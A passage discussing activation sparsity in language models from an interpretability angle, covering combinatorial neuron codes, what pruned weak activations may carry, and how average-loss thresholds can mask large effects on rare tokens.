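Efficiency researchers record how many neurons are active, but interpretation also depends on which neurons are active together. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and exactly two fire for each token. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features, one per pair, without confusing them. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so its activity alone doesn't identify the feature. Another layer could also have two active neurons per token, but with one meaning for each neuron. With 29 active neurons out of 5,632, there are about 10⁷⁸ possible combinations, so a layer with few active neurons could still represent many features as combinations.

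Cetin and colleagues mention that active neurons tend to be similar within a passage of text, but only because this helps a chip reuse weights it has already loaded. An interpretability researcher would want to know whether the neurons that fire together form recognisable groups, and whether each group affects the output in a consistent way.

Counting the neurons that remain after weak activations are deleted also doesn't show what the deleted activations did. A linear correction like Shabalin and Piotrowski's can restore only the part of their effect that is predictable from the remaining neurons. The rest might be noise, or it might be many weak signals that matter together. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect from informal inspection that weak activations can be at least as interpretable as strong ones, but they didn't study this.

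A large effect on rare tokens can also barely change the average loss. If deleting small activations raised the loss by 9 nats on one token in 1,000 and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by 0.009 nats and perplexity by 0.9%. That is within the 1% limit Luo and colleagues used, so their method would count the deleted neurons as inactive even on the tokens where deleting them raised the loss.
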